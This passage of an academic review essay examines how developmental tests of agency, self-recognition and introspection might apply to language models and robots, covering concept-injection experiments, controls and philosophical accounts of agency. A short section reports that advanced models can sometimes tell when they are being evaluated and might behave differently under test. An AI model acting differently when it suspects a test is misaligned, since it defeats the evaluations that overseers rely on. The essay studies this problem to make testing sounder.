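He then repeated the test, adding this vector to the activations for the sentence before the reply. The visible text was the same, but Claude Opus 4.1 was less likely to call the word an accident. In one example, it accepted "bread" as intentional and made up a reason for having thought of it.

Lindsey used 50 pairs of sentences and words, and compared the matching word's vector with two controls, no vector and the vector for a random other word. To be cautious, he measured the effect against whichever control had the lower rate of "accident" answers. Suppose the model answers "accident" in 90% of trials with no vector, 80% with a random one and 45% with the matching one. The effect is then 80 minus 45, or 35 percentage points.

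Adding the vector after the reply had no similar effect. Lindsey also measured whether the model could still copy out the sentence, because the vector might simply have changed what the model seemed to have read. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in other Claude models.

In one respect, this test is better than any psychologists can give a child, because nobody can plant an intention in a child and see whether her answer changes. But replacing the model's reply is like moving a child's arm for her, whereas a knee-jerk is produced by her own leg. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they occasionally output a word to which they had assigned a very low probability. Asking a model about those words would be closer to asking a child about a knee-jerk, and could show whether the model can recognise an output as its own but unplanned.

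The experiment also shows how the model can be wrong, since with the vector in place it reports choosing a word that it didn't choose. People might make the same mistake if the theory of apparent mental causation is right, because they would feel responsible for any event that followed a fitting thought. The simplest mechanism that Lindsey considers is a check on how likely the reply was, given the earlier activations. This is a kind of comparator, so it also faces the objection by Zaadnoordijk and colleagues that a match between a thought and a word doesn't amount to knowing that one caused the other.

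The vector may also represent the topic of bread rather than an intention to say "bread". To test this, an experimenter could add the vector and tell the model to name anything except food. If the model still accepted "bread" as intentional, its answer would depend on the topic and not on what it had planned to say.

### Follow-ups and criticism

Asvin G. and Lindsey ran a related test on Llama-3.1-70B. In one version, the model chose a food, wrote about it and correctly reported that nobody had inserted the start of its answer. When the researchers replaced the model's stored record of the request with that of a different request, such as one to describe haggis, the model wrongly reported an insertion. They could produce this error on all eight topics they tried, including food, sport and philosophers.

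The reverse swap made the model accept text that had been inserted. In four of five subjects, the probability of reporting an insertion fell from at least 0.56 to below 0.01. The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, which suggests that the model makes the comparison only when asked.

They interpret these results as the model comparing its answer with a stored intention. But the record they replaced also contained the request. A person who remembered being asked to describe haggis would find an answer about pizza odd, whatever she had planned to write. Lindsey's earlier experiment partly avoids this problem because he checked the model's memory of the sentence. He is an author of both studies, so the second is not an independent replication.

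Other groups have mostly studied a different Lindsey experiment, in which he adds a vector representing a concept and asks the model whether it detects an "injected thought". At the best setting, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. The publicly released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without a vector.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this test with 821 concepts in two large open models. A Qwen model reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of trials with coherent answers, depending on where in the network they added the vector. It named the right concept in at most 13.9%, and about three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". The researchers conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is. Some detections may also reflect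 a tendency to say yes to strange questions. At one setting, an injection led Qwen to report in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether the models detect the injection at all. They added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic, but did not change its activations. Two models that had passed the original test often reported an injected thought in this condition too. When the researchers offered a separate answer for manipulation through the prompt, the models still couldn't distinguish it from injection.

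Singh and colleagues argue that introspection, in the strong sense, requires a system to represent its own states, not just react to them. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number passed a threshold could detect injections reliably without representing anything about itself. By that standard, the "bread" experiment shows that the model's answer depends on an earlier internal state, which someone reading only the transcript couldn't know. It doesn't show that the model represents that state as an intention. Neither group repeated the "bread" experiment itself, so it still needs independent replication.

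### Playing a part

A language model might also pass a test by playing a character who would pass it. Asvin G. and Lindsey describe a common view that a language model is a simulator, able to produce any character found in its training text without being any of them. On this view, a model that says "I didn't mean to say that" is producing a line that suits the Assistant character. Lindsey notes that the training text contains many examples of people introspecting, which give models "a playbook" for acting as if they introspect.

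His experiment provides some evidence against pure role-play, because the conversation stayed the same while the answer changed with the model's internal state. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) adds to this evidence. A Qwen model almost always denied that anyone had injected a concept, but after it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. If the document had just encouraged the model to act like an introspective machine, false alarms should have risen much more.

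Role-play can also hide an ability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that detection improved by about 50% when researchers suppressed the part of a model's activations associated with refusing requests. A model that denies noticing anything may therefore be following its training about what an AI should claim.

### Knowing that it is a test

Wang and colleagues cite evidence that advanced models can sometimes detect when someone is evaluating them, and warn that this threatens the validity of the results. This problem differs from contamination because a model that has never seen a particular story about a marble may still recognise the type from its short sentences, two containers and closing question. It might then keep careful track of who knows what during the test but not in ordinary use.

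Children also respond to the test situation, as when a child leaves a mark on her face because an adult put it there. But a model, unlike a child, may have been trained on text that explains how the test is scored. One solution is to observe whether a model uses the ability without being asked. Suppose a model is helping two colleagues with a report, and one changes the deadline while the other is away. Researchers could record whether the model tells the absent colleague about the change. That would require the same reasoning as the question about Sally, in a setting that looks much less like a test.

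### Long tasks

Language models can also plan and carry out multi-step tasks, as GPT-5 did in about 80% of the tasks set by Slater and colleagues. Sending Sally out of the room to move the marble resembles the means-end behaviour that Piaget saw in infants.

However, the developmental tests mostly depend on what happens when something changes: the mobile stops moving, the cartoon gets boring or the leg jerks by itself. A model can complete a long task without facing any such change, so success alone doesn't meet these criteria. To adapt the devaluation test, researchers could tell the model halfway through that nobody needs Sally to be wrong any more, without telling it to stop. If it dropped the steps that served only that purpose and carried on with the rest, this would be evidence that the result was guiding its actions, although the goal would still have come from the researchers.

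## Combining tests and ruling out imitation

Passing the mark test is weaker evidence of self-recognition in a robot than in a child. A two-year-old who passes has probably recognised herself in the mirror, because few children pass without that capacity. But an engineer can build or train a machine to pass without it, and the robot Nao reached for its sticker without recognising itself.

### What a pass is worth

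Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how large the difference can be:

probability of the capacity after a pass = (*p* × *h*) / (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *p* is the probability, before testing, that the system has the capacity, *h* is the probability that a system with the capacity passes, and *f* is the probability that a system without it passes. The figures below are assumptions chosen to illustrate the rule.

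In a hypothetical group of 1,000 machines, 50 (5%) have the capacity. If 90% of those 50 pass the test, and 60% of the other 950 also pass, then 45 machines with the capacity and 570 without it pass. A pass therefore raises the probability that a machine has the capacity from 5% to only 7% (45 of 615). Better controls might cut the pass rate among machines without the capacity from 60% to 5%. About 48 of them would then pass, and the probability after a pass would be 49%.

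If a child comes from an age group in which half have the capacity, passing the test with better controls would raise the probability that the child has it to 95%. The difference from 49% is due entirely to the starting probability. Psychologists know a lot about any two-year-old from studying other two-year-olds, but they have no comparable group for a new kind of machine.

Suppose a machine without the capacity being tested has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a developer builds 20 different machines like this, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass, and the developer may then report only that one. Training has a similar effect, since it repeatedly adjusts a program in whatever direction improves its score.

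Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, warn that judging agency by behaviour alone risks mistaking mimicry for agency, and that behaviour can also hide a capacity, as when the best poker player loses because of bad cards. Stricter controls can make a test miss the capacity more often. If they also reduced the pass rate among machines with the capacity from 90% to 50%, the probability that a machine that passed had the capacity would be 34% instead of 49%. The extinction burst, used as a test for infants, may also miss some who have the capacity.

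### Seven controls and a lamp

Suppose a team claims that its robot registers which events it causes. In the test, the robot waves its arm in front of two lamps. One flashes whenever the arm moves, and the other flashes equally often but at random. The robot has to point to the lamp it controls. The table lists seven controls in an order the team could follow.

| Control | In the lamp test | What it helps to rule out | What it leaves open |
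|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the pass mark in advance | Require 18 correct choices in 20 new trials | Choosing a flattering measure after seeing the results | Whether the measure is a good one |
| Run a baseline system | Test a program that only counts flashes during movements | That simple rule, if the program fails | Simple rules that nobody tried |
| Break the link between action and effect | Disconnect the lamp from the arm | A fixed preference for that lamp | A reaction to any change in the lamp |
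| Use a matched but non-causal control | Replay the lamp's earlier flashes while the robot moves | A response to the number or rhythm of flashes | A response to coincidence instead of cause |
| Remove the supposed mechanism | Delete the robot's copy of its motor commands | Success that doesn't depend on that copy | Damage to something else the robot needs |
| Change the surface of the task | Use buzzers, new positions or a short delay | Memorised answers and clues specific to lamps | A shortcut that works in every version |
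| Inspect internal states | Look for a state that marks a flash as self-caused | A right answer with no such state behind it | Whether the robot experiences anything |

The counting program would pass the original lamp test, so the team would have to make the test harder. The team could sound a tone that prompts the robot to wave and also switches on the lamp. The flashes would coincide with the robot's movements, but the movements would not cause them. The robot could find this out by waving when there was no tone, or by keeping still when there was one.

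Baseline systems also provide an estimate of *f* in Bayes' rule, but it takes many of them to show that *f* is low. If none of 20 baseline systems passes, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% requires 59 baselines, all of which fail. The baselines also need to resemble the machines that developers build, including ones trained on similar tests.

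*From Prediction to Self*, Ye's study of a small network that learned the effects of its own actions, applies most of these controls and shows several ways they can go wrong. In the first version of the preprint, two of the comparison methods contained programming errors, and no learning signal reached the part of the network that chose the actions. Both methods still did badly after Ye corrected them. But a broken comparison method makes the main system look better than it is, so researchers should first check that each comparison method can do some easier task.

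In another experiment, Ye disconnected the network's action for 2,000 steps. Its prediction accuracy recovered to 74.8% of the earlier level, while a control network, whose "actions" were noise with matching statistics, recovered to only 57.2%. Both networks had lost an input with the same statistical pattern, so the difference between them is better evidence that the causal link mattered than either figure alone.

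The matched control mattered more in a test of the word "i". Ye trained a simple decoder to match phrases such as "i moved" to the network's state just after it had acted, and "the world changed" to its state during long quiet periods. The decoder was right 80.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the control it was right 64.4% of the time, so almost half of its improvement over guessing didn't depend on the network causing anything.

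Ye then changed the surface of the task by using new sentences, such as "i jumped", and accuracy was 83.8%. The change was small because only the verb was new. A sentence like "i was pushed" would be a better test, since it is about the speaker but doesn't make the speaker the cause.

Removing a mechanism can show that what looks like one ability is two. An extra input that tracked recent actions had greatly improved the decoder's ability to detect that the network had just acted. But the network didn't need this input to use its current action in prediction. Knowing the current action improved prediction about as much without the input (81.1%) as with it (80.7%).

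Inspecting internal states can also be misleading. A decoder could tell with about 70% accuracy whether Ye's network was acting, but Ye attributes this to the current observation, which still contained the action's effect, rather than to a lasting record of having acted.

Ye also set seven pass marks for the first stage of the study and reported that the network failed one. But some of the marks were easy. One required the network to recover by more than 50% after a disturbance, and it recovered by 95%. Fixing a mark in advance prevents researchers from lowering it later, but they can still set it too low. Publishing the marks before the experiment would let other researchers object to any that are too easy.

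### One model for many experiments

Passing several tests is stronger evidence than passing one, provided the same shortcut doesn't work on all of them. With the better controls from the first example, a machine that passed two independent tests would have a 94% chance of having the capacity. If every machine that passed the first test by a shortcut could also use it on the second, the chance would be only 46%. That is slightly lower than after a single pass, because the second test would eliminate a few machines that have the capacity but none that used the shortcut.

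Butz and colleagues argue that a single model that worked in a robot across all the experiments would be a stronger model of a human-like minimal self. The main robot versions of the rubber hand and mirror experiments used different robots with different programs. Hinz and colleagues' formula for combining sight and touch would not help a robot look for a sticker in a mirror. Butz and colleagues would also add experiments, including one on controlling objects outside the body and others based on how infants explore.

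An engineer could defeat this plan by installing a separate program for each experiment and a switch that selects the right one. To prevent this, the organisers could keep some experiments secret until the team has submitted its robot. They could also check whether the robot's mistakes on different experiments are related. Butz and colleagues suggest that such models may help to explain disorders of the self, such as schizophrenia. If weakening one part of a model reproduced patients' errors on several tests, it would be less plausible that the model used a separate program for each test.

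### Asking observers

Another way to cover many abilities is to let a person interact with the machine and judge it as a whole. In Turing's original test from 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Prescott and Camilleri (2019), in *The Synthetic Psychology of the Self*, describe a hierarchy of such tests by Steven Harnad:

- T1 covers a narrow skill, such as chess.
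- T2 is Turing's test, in which the machine has to converse like a human.
- T3 requires a robot that matches humans in both language and physical action.
- T4 also requires it to match human biology in detail.

In an embodied Turing test, the judge observes physical behaviour, as in T3. Butz and colleagues think that movement-based versions are better suited to testing agency than a written conversation, but that they share its main weakness. These tests measure whether people attribute agency to the machine, which people do partly because of how it looks and moves. Two robots running the same program could therefore get different results if one had a friendlier face. Testing the program in several bodies would show how much appearance mattered, but the test would still measure people's impressions.

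Prescott and Camilleri discuss a variant they call the Garland test, after Alex Garland, who wrote the film *Ex Machina*. The judge knows from the start that she is dealing with a robot, and the robot passes if she still comes to feel that it has a mind of its own. The robot no longer has to convince anyone that it is human, but the result still depends on the impression it makes on the judge.

Prescott and Camilleri report that when everything works on their humanoid robot, iCub, even people who helped build its control systems can begin to feel as though "someone is home". They find this encouraging, but it also suggests that knowing how a machine works doesn't stop a judge from forming this impression, which makes the Garland test less reliable as a test of the machine.

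Prescott and Camilleri therefore propose a level between T3 and T4, which they call T3.5. A robot at this level has to behave like a human and also have a human-like cognitive architecture, meaning that its main processes are organised as psychologists and neuroscientists think ours are. This combines a behavioural test with an inspection of the robot's internal workings, and would exclude a robot that had merely stored the right responses. But they take the architecture from current theories of the mind, so if a theory is wrong, a robot that matches it will not match people.

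### Building a self in parts

Prescott and Camilleri divide the self into six components to decide what the architecture should contain. The ecological self senses its body and distinguishes it from the world, and the agential self selects actions and knows which events it has caused. The extended self has a past and a future, the interpersonal self treats other people as selves, and the conceptual self has beliefs about who it is. The private self is the feeling of being something. Prescott and Camilleri link each component to phenomena that could serve as benchmarks for a person or a robot.

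Several research groups have given iCub parts of five of these. It can learn a map of its body, remember faces, voices and actions, work out what a person standing elsewhere can see, learn gestures by imitation and talk about past events. Nobody tried to build the private self. Prescott and Camilleri plan to build the rest and then use the Garland test to see whether an impression of a private self emerges, but that part of the result would again depend on the judge.

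The evidence that the self has separate components comes partly from people with brain damage. A man known as N.N., who lost much of his memory after a traffic accident, could still talk about himself and his preferences, but his mind went blank when someone asked what he might do tomorrow. If even a human self can lose one component and keep others, an artificial system could have a high total score across the benchmarks and still lack a component. Researchers should therefore report each component separately, above all the agential one.

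### The three-arm test

Butz and colleagues also propose a new experiment, based on problem-solving studies with apes. An agent looks at a screen that shows three arms, two of which are fake. It can't sense its own posture well enough to know which arm is its own. A hammer then appears above one of the arms. The agent should raise a finger and watch which arm does the same. If the hammer is above that arm, the agent should pull its arm away. Otherwise, it should keep still.

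The test combines body ownership with agency, because the agent identifies its arm by acting and seeing the result. It also requires an action whose only purpose is to get information. Butz and colleagues present it as a design and report no results.

Anyone who runs the test will have to choose the pass mark carefully, because a robot that never moves will respond correctly two thirds of the time if the hammer appears above each arm equally often. A short program could also get a perfect score by raising a finger, finding the arm that moved and pulling it away if the hammer is above it, so the designers should not program or reward the finger movement. They could then check whether the robot raises its finger only when this is useful, and stops when its sense of posture is good enough to identify the arm.

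A harder version could make all three arms copy the finger. Raising the finger would then no longer help the robot distinguish the arms, and a robot that understood why it was raising its finger should try something else or treat the question as unsettled. The short program would find three moving arms and either fail or pick one arbitrarily.

### Levels and ages

Instead of adding up separate passes, a researcher could arrange abilities in stages and ask which one a machine has reached. Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis (2008), in *Criteria for Consciousness in Artificial Intelligent Agents*, proposed a scale of this kind called ConsScale, and *ConsScale* (2010) presents a more developed version. It rates functional consciousness, not agency, but it borrows several of the same developmental milestones. Arrabales describes its 13 levels, numbered from −1 to 11, in *ConsScale Levels of Consciousness*.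 These are some of them:

| Level | Comparison | Typical abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2, Reactive | Virus | Fixed reflexes |
| 3, Adaptive | Earthworm | Learning new reflexes |
| 5, Executive | Four-legged mammals | Switching between several goals |
| 7, Self-conscious | 18-month-old child | Recognising itself in a mirror, using tools, making plans that include itself |
| 8, Empathic | Chimpanzee | Treating others as selves, working with them towards a common goal |
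| 9, Social | 4-year-old child | Lying, knowing that others have beliefs about its beliefs |
| 10, Human-like | Adult human | Accurate verbal reports, creating a culture |

Each level includes those below it, so passing a single test by design counts for much less. Nao's success with the sticker wouldn't put it at level 7 unless it could also switch between goals and learn from emotional evaluations of its own actions.

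Language models are harder to place. Some handle false-belief stories, which belong around level 9. But level −1, "Disembodied", covers systems with no clear boundary with their surroundings. The 2008 paper accepts a simulated body as well as a physical one, but a model that only exchanges text arguably has neither. Such a model could therefore rank near the bottom of the scale even though some of its answers match those of a four-year-old.

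In 2008, Arrabales and his co-authors gave three reasons for not judging artificial agents by human criteria: machines have different mechanisms, don't grow up in a human culture, and can't report on themselves accurately. Language models seem to weaken the third reason because they produce fluent reports about themselves, though it is often unclear whether these are accurate. The second reason is hard to reconcile with a scale that compares machines to children of particular ages. The researchers defend such comparisons as a way to help people understand what a class of machines can do. Elsewhere, Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis say that such measures should focus first on cognitive abilities, and that it is not yet known whether they can help detect subjective experience.

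### Must machines pass in the same order?

A staged scale is valid only if its milestones are in the right order. Children may reach one milestone before another because the earlier ability makes the later one possible. But the order may also depend on when their muscles and brains mature, or on how much language a test requires. Only the first explanation would give a reason to expect the same order in a machine.

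Prescott (2026) offers some support for this in *Developmental Scaffolding of the Sense of Self*, which argues that brain systems beneath the cortex, available from birth, support the later development of their counterparts in the cortex. On that account, a machine that skipped the early abilities would lack the support that children have for acquiring the later ones. It could still acquire the later abilities in another way, for example from text about people who have them.

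Robots already depart from the order seen in children. Preschool children struggle to describe past events coherently, and Prescott and Camilleri suggest that a child's concept of herself may grow out of her memories of events. In the iCub robot, one group built the system that tells stories about the past and another built the memory for events. Connecting the two was still a long-term goal in 2019, so the robot could tell a story without using the memory system that was supposed to give the words their meaning.

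There is no good reason to require artificial systems to pass the tests in the same order as children, but researchers should investigate a pass that comes out of order. If a system correctly answers questions about Sally's beliefs but can't keep track of what it has just done, they should check whether it got the answers some other way, such as from contaminated training data. Passing in the right order proves little, because an engineer can add the abilities one by one in the order a textbook gives.

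To test whether one ability supports another, researchers could train many copies of a system and block the early ability in half of them, an experiment that would be unethical with children. If the later ability then appeared only in the other half, that would be evidence that it depends on the early one in that system.

### A necessary condition for agency

Kagan and colleagues take a different approach and ask how a system processes information. They want a measure that applies equally to computers, robots and living neurons grown in a laboratory, and they sort systems into three classes:

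Class I: *R*(*t*) = *α*(*t*) × *I*(*t*) + *ε*(*t*)

Class II: *R*(*t*) = *T*[*I*(*t*)] + *ε*(*t*)

Class III: *R*ₜ = *T*ₜ[*I*ₜ] + *ε*ₜ, where *T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ)

*I* is the input, *R* the response and *ε* random noise. A Class I system has no memory and only scales its input by *α*. A Class II system applies a fixed rule, *T*, which can take earlier inputs into account. In a Class III system the rule itself changes, and *G* determines the next rule from the current rule and the latest response. Kagan and colleagues hold that being in Class III is necessary but not sufficient for genuine agency.

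Three made-up devices show the difference. Each receives the number 2 three times. The first doubles its input and returns 4, 4 and 4. The second adds half of its previous output to the input and returns 2, 3 and 3.5. The third starts by doubling its input, but cuts its multiplier by 10% after every output above 3, so it returns 4, 3.6 and 3.24.

Kagan and colleagues simulated one device of each class: a thermostat, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it) and a memristor that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity. They plotted each device's output against its input. The thermostat produced two straight lines, which means it had no memory. The ordinary memristor kept tracing the same loop, a sign of memory with a fixed rule. The adaptive memristor's loop gradually shifted.

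Two further measures tracked change over time. The researchers fitted a straight line to the input and output in overlapping four-second windows, whose slope measured how strongly the device was responding. They also measured how far the output lagged when the input changed sign. Both slope and lag changed over the session for the adaptive memristor, but stayed constant for the thermostat and for the ordinary memristor once it had settled.

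These measures have so far separated only three simulations whose class the researchers already knew. The simulated thermostat is also unusual because it switches on and off on a fixed timetable regardless of its input. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats as examples of both Class I and Class II. They say their measures don't quantify adaptivity precisely, though they call the hierarchy quantifiable in the paper's title. A motor that wears out with use would also respond differently over time because of its past activity, so such a change is weak evidence of anything like agency.

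A deeper problem is that the line between Class II and Class III depends on how a device is described. If the third made-up device's multiplier counts as part of its memory, its rule is "multiply the input by the stored number, and cut that number by 10% if the output is above 3". This rule never changes, so the device belongs to Class II, whereas under the earlier description it belongs to Class III. For the hierarchy to give definite answers, its definitions need to specify which of a system's changing quantities count as memory and which as part of the rule.

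If they can fix this, the hierarchy would make it possible to exclude a system that passes every behavioural test, because on their view nothing outside Class III is an agent. Membership of Class III would be only weak evidence of agency. If all agents and 80% of other machines belonged to it, finding that a machine belonged would raise the probability that it is an agent from 5% to only 6%. The babybot would probably belong to Class III, because each success changes how likely it is to move a limb.

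The hierarchy can also conflict with the behavioural tests. Suppose that, of the two lever programs, the look-ahead program has finished learning while the caching program still updates its stored value after every press. The look-ahead program applies a fixed rule to what it remembers, which puts it in Class II, while the caching program's changing response to the lever puts it in Class III. But only the look-ahead program stops pressing when the food becomes worthless. Kagan and colleagues would have to either deny that the look-ahead program is an agent while its learning is off or accept that a system can act for a goal without changing its own rule.

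## What genuine agency might require beyond a pass

Suppose a robot passes every one of these tests under good controls. It picks out the lamp it controls, stops working for a result that has lost its value, and can tell a planned kick from a lucky reflex. The baseline systems all fail, and nobody programmed the answers into the robot or rewarded it for them. People could accept all of this and still disagree about whether the robot is an agent, because they disagree about what agency is.

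Yin and Wu (2026), in *Generative models of living development*, a theoretical article on artificial life, distinguish three claims that someone might make about such a robot:

1. Agentic functionality: the robot coordinates its sensing and its actions by itself, in relation to goals or internal variables.
2. Agency-like organisation: the robot also maintains itself, has its own standards of better and worse, and has become a particular individual through its history with its surroundings.
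3. Genuine agency: the robot has a first-person perspective or a sense of agency.

Yin and Wu think that artificial systems can demonstrate the first two requirements, but they leave open whether such systems can demonstrate the third. Most developmental tests bear only on the first requirement. Even the look-ahead lever program, which stopped pressing once food was worthless, arguably meets that requirement in a small way.

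### Is the right organisation enough?

Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, so for them a system with the right organisation is an agent whatever it is made of. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) rejects this view but explains its appeal. For example, someone reads that it will rain, knows that umbrellas keep rain off and takes one. For a functionalist, the inference is what matters, and a person can make it as well from reading the forecast as from seeing the clouds. A language model can make the same inference, and although it has no arms to pick up the umbrella, it can tell someone else to take it.

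The way psychologists treat children also supports functionalism. When a child stops touching the icon for a boring cartoon, psychologists conclude that she had been touching it to see the cartoon, without first checking whether she has a metabolism or an inner life. If a robot changes its behaviour for the same reason, it seems arbitrary to ask more of it. Kagan and colleagues adopt a similar rule that two systems with the same informational properties should get the same description, whatever they are made of.

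Psychologists don't check whether children are alive or have experiences, because every child they meet is alive and, as almost everyone assumes, has experiences. No experiment on children has separated the right organisation from life and experience, so the experiments can't show that organisation is enough for agency without them.

Functionalists also have to say which organisation agency requires. According to Barandiaran and Almendros, the philosopher Luciano Floridi counts a system as an agent if it can perform actions without outside control, and describes systems like GPT as "agency without intelligence". They find this too liberal, because not everything a system does is an action. Someone blown into a bike by the wind, for example, has not acted, unlike someone who reaches for it. Ferreira's stricter account in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires perception, commitments,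 a way of weighing what matters, limits on what the system may do, and feedback, all working together. Ferreira works for the AI company Wyrde AI and reports no experiments.

Others doubt that current systems have the mental states that agency requires. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note that philosophers commonly explain actions by an agent's beliefs, desires and reasons, and suggest that AI agents lack the basic characteristics of genuine agency because they are not known to have such states. A functionalist would answer that a state that functions as a belief is a belief, and that we would use well-controlled tests to find out whether a machine has any. On this view, the robot's passes are strong evidence of agency but not proof, because any set of tests covers only some of the situations the robot could meet.

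### Having something at stake

For Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, the robot's passes would leave out most of what matters. They set three conditions. A system must define itself as an individual, be an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings, and regulate this activity by norms of its own. They apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Does the system make itself an individual? | Is it the active source? | Does what happens serve its own norms? | Agency? |
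|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No, the container holds it together | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten kept warm by its mother | Yes | No, the mother is | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second condition is harder to state than it looks. An agent doesn't have to supply the energy for its actions, since a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define the condition by control over the interaction:

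d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*), under conditions *Q*

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*), under conditions *Q*

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), for a limited time, where *p* is part of *Q*

In the first two equations, the system's state, *S*, and the environment's state, *E*, affect each other. *Q* is the set of conditions under which they do so, such as standing on solid ground. In the third, the system changes some of those conditions, *p*. A diver and a person who slips off a cliff fall in almost the same way, but only the diver changed *p* by jumping.

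The third condition separates a bacterium from most robots. A bacterium constantly rebuilds itself from what it takes in, and falls apart if it stops. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that it therefore has something it ought to do for its own sake, whatever an observer thinks. A robot's standards usually come from its designers, and it remains intact if it fails to meet them.

Yin and Wu don't restrict agency to living things, so a machine could in principle qualify. They suggest that a variable labeled "energy" or "pain" would count as evidence only if it helped to keep the system working, constrained many of its actions and made the system vulnerable when someone disturbed the variable. The system's own history would also have to be able to change how the system works.

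Imagine two cleaning robots. The first has a number called "hunger" that rises until the robot returns to its dock, but if an engineer fixes the number at zero, the robot keeps cleaning on mains power. The second loses what it has learned whenever its power runs low, so it has to weigh every trip against that risk, and gradually learns which rooms are worth the battery power. The second comes much closer to meeting Yin and Wu's criteria, even if both robots score the same on the mobile and mirror tests.

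### Language models and the three conditions

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the same conditions to language models such as ChatGPT. They find it hard even to say whether the individual would be the text in process, the network's fixed operations or the hardware underneath. None of these produces or maintains itself. The model also has no norms of its own, because people chose the error that training reduces, and nothing is at risk for the model if it fails.

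As further evidence, they say that a model never notices its mistakes unless someone prompts it to look. But they mention elsewhere in the paper that developers have built self-evaluation into reasoning models, which makes this evidence less persuasive now.

Their verdict on the remaining condition is mixed. A prompt starts the model off, but each word it writes becomes part of its next input, and with memory and tools it can shape much more of what it responds to later. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) reports that, in testing, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser and developed ways to exploit them, almost always without human guidance after the first prompt. It is hard to call such a system merely reactive, though it still doesn't maintain itself or have anything to lose.

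The main difficulty for this view is that people can act without maintaining themselves. A patient on life support can decide to change her will. People also go hungry to keep a promise, which Yin and Wu give as an example of norms conflicting with biological advantage. Self-maintenance may explain how agency first arose without being part of what agency is.

Barandiaran and Almendros think a network of habits can sustain itself much as a body does. A philosopher who struggles to get a sentence right is keeping up the habits that make her a philosopher, and those habits give her standards beyond survival. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), Barandiaran likewise traces agency from self-sustaining protocells to human autonomy.

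This makes the view more plausible for people but harder to use against machines. Suppose a language-model agent keeps notes on how it works, follows them and revises them after each job. Some of its ways of working might then persist only because it keeps using them, and its lack of a metabolism would no longer be enough to rule it out as an agent. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that the model would run just as well if someone deleted the notes, whereas a person who lost all her habits could hardly function. Researchers could then test how much of the system depends on the pattern by deleting parts of the pattern.

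### A first-person perspective

Yin and Wu's third level comes from a model in cognitive semiotics, the study of how minds make meaning. According to this model, genuine agency requires at least minimal subjectivity. One argument for this is that a goal has to matter to someone. If a robot has no experiences, nothing satisfies or disappoints it, and "its goal" is just shorthand for the state its program tends to bring about. That would be true of both cleaning robots.

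Blindsight offers some support. Kagan and colleagues discuss people with damage to the visual cortex who respond to things they can't consciously see, but report no sense of agency over those responses. So fairly complex behaviour can occur without the experience of acting. But Kagan and colleagues also suggest that these responses follow fixed rules, which could equally explain why they don't seem like full actions. The case therefore doesn't show that the responses fall short of full action because the experience is missing.

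Critics of the view that agency requires conscious experience can point out that people often act with little awareness of what they are doing, as when a driver brakes while thinking about dinner. Defenders can reply that the driver is conscious and could attend to the pedal at any moment, so the example doesn't show that something with no experiences at all could act.

The more serious problem is finding evidence of experience. Yin and Wu say that even complete access to a machine's internal variables is third-person evidence and can't replace a first-person perspective. Evidence about a three-month-old is also third-person, since the infant can't report anything. People attribute experience to infants because infants are similar to older humans, who can describe theirs. Robots have no comparable similarity to beings that can describe their experience, and a language model's reports may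 come from its training text.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a machine could have experiences. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) notes that biological views of consciousness rule out experiences in any AI system. It also cites a 2020 survey in which about half of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards accepting consciousness in future AI systems, while 22% rejected or leaned towards rejecting it. If genuine agency requires experience, passing a test cannot establish agency until someone settles that dispute.

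### Agency relative to an observer

Functionalists, enactivists (as supporters of the self-maintenance view are often called) and those who require experience all assume that there is a fact about whether the robot is an agent. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the answer depends on choices made by whoever asks. They start from the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, which they divide into four, and argue that an observer has to make a choice about each:

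- Boundary: Niels Bohr's example was a person using a stick, which might or might not count as part of the person.
- Source of action: whether a system causes its own actions can depend on which variables the observer includes in a causal model.
- Goal: a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees.
- Adaptation: a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

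The argument about goals draws on a result from machine learning. Researchers sometimes try to infer a system's reward from its behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Behaviour alone can't rule it out, so the observer has to add a principle, such as preferring simple explanations.

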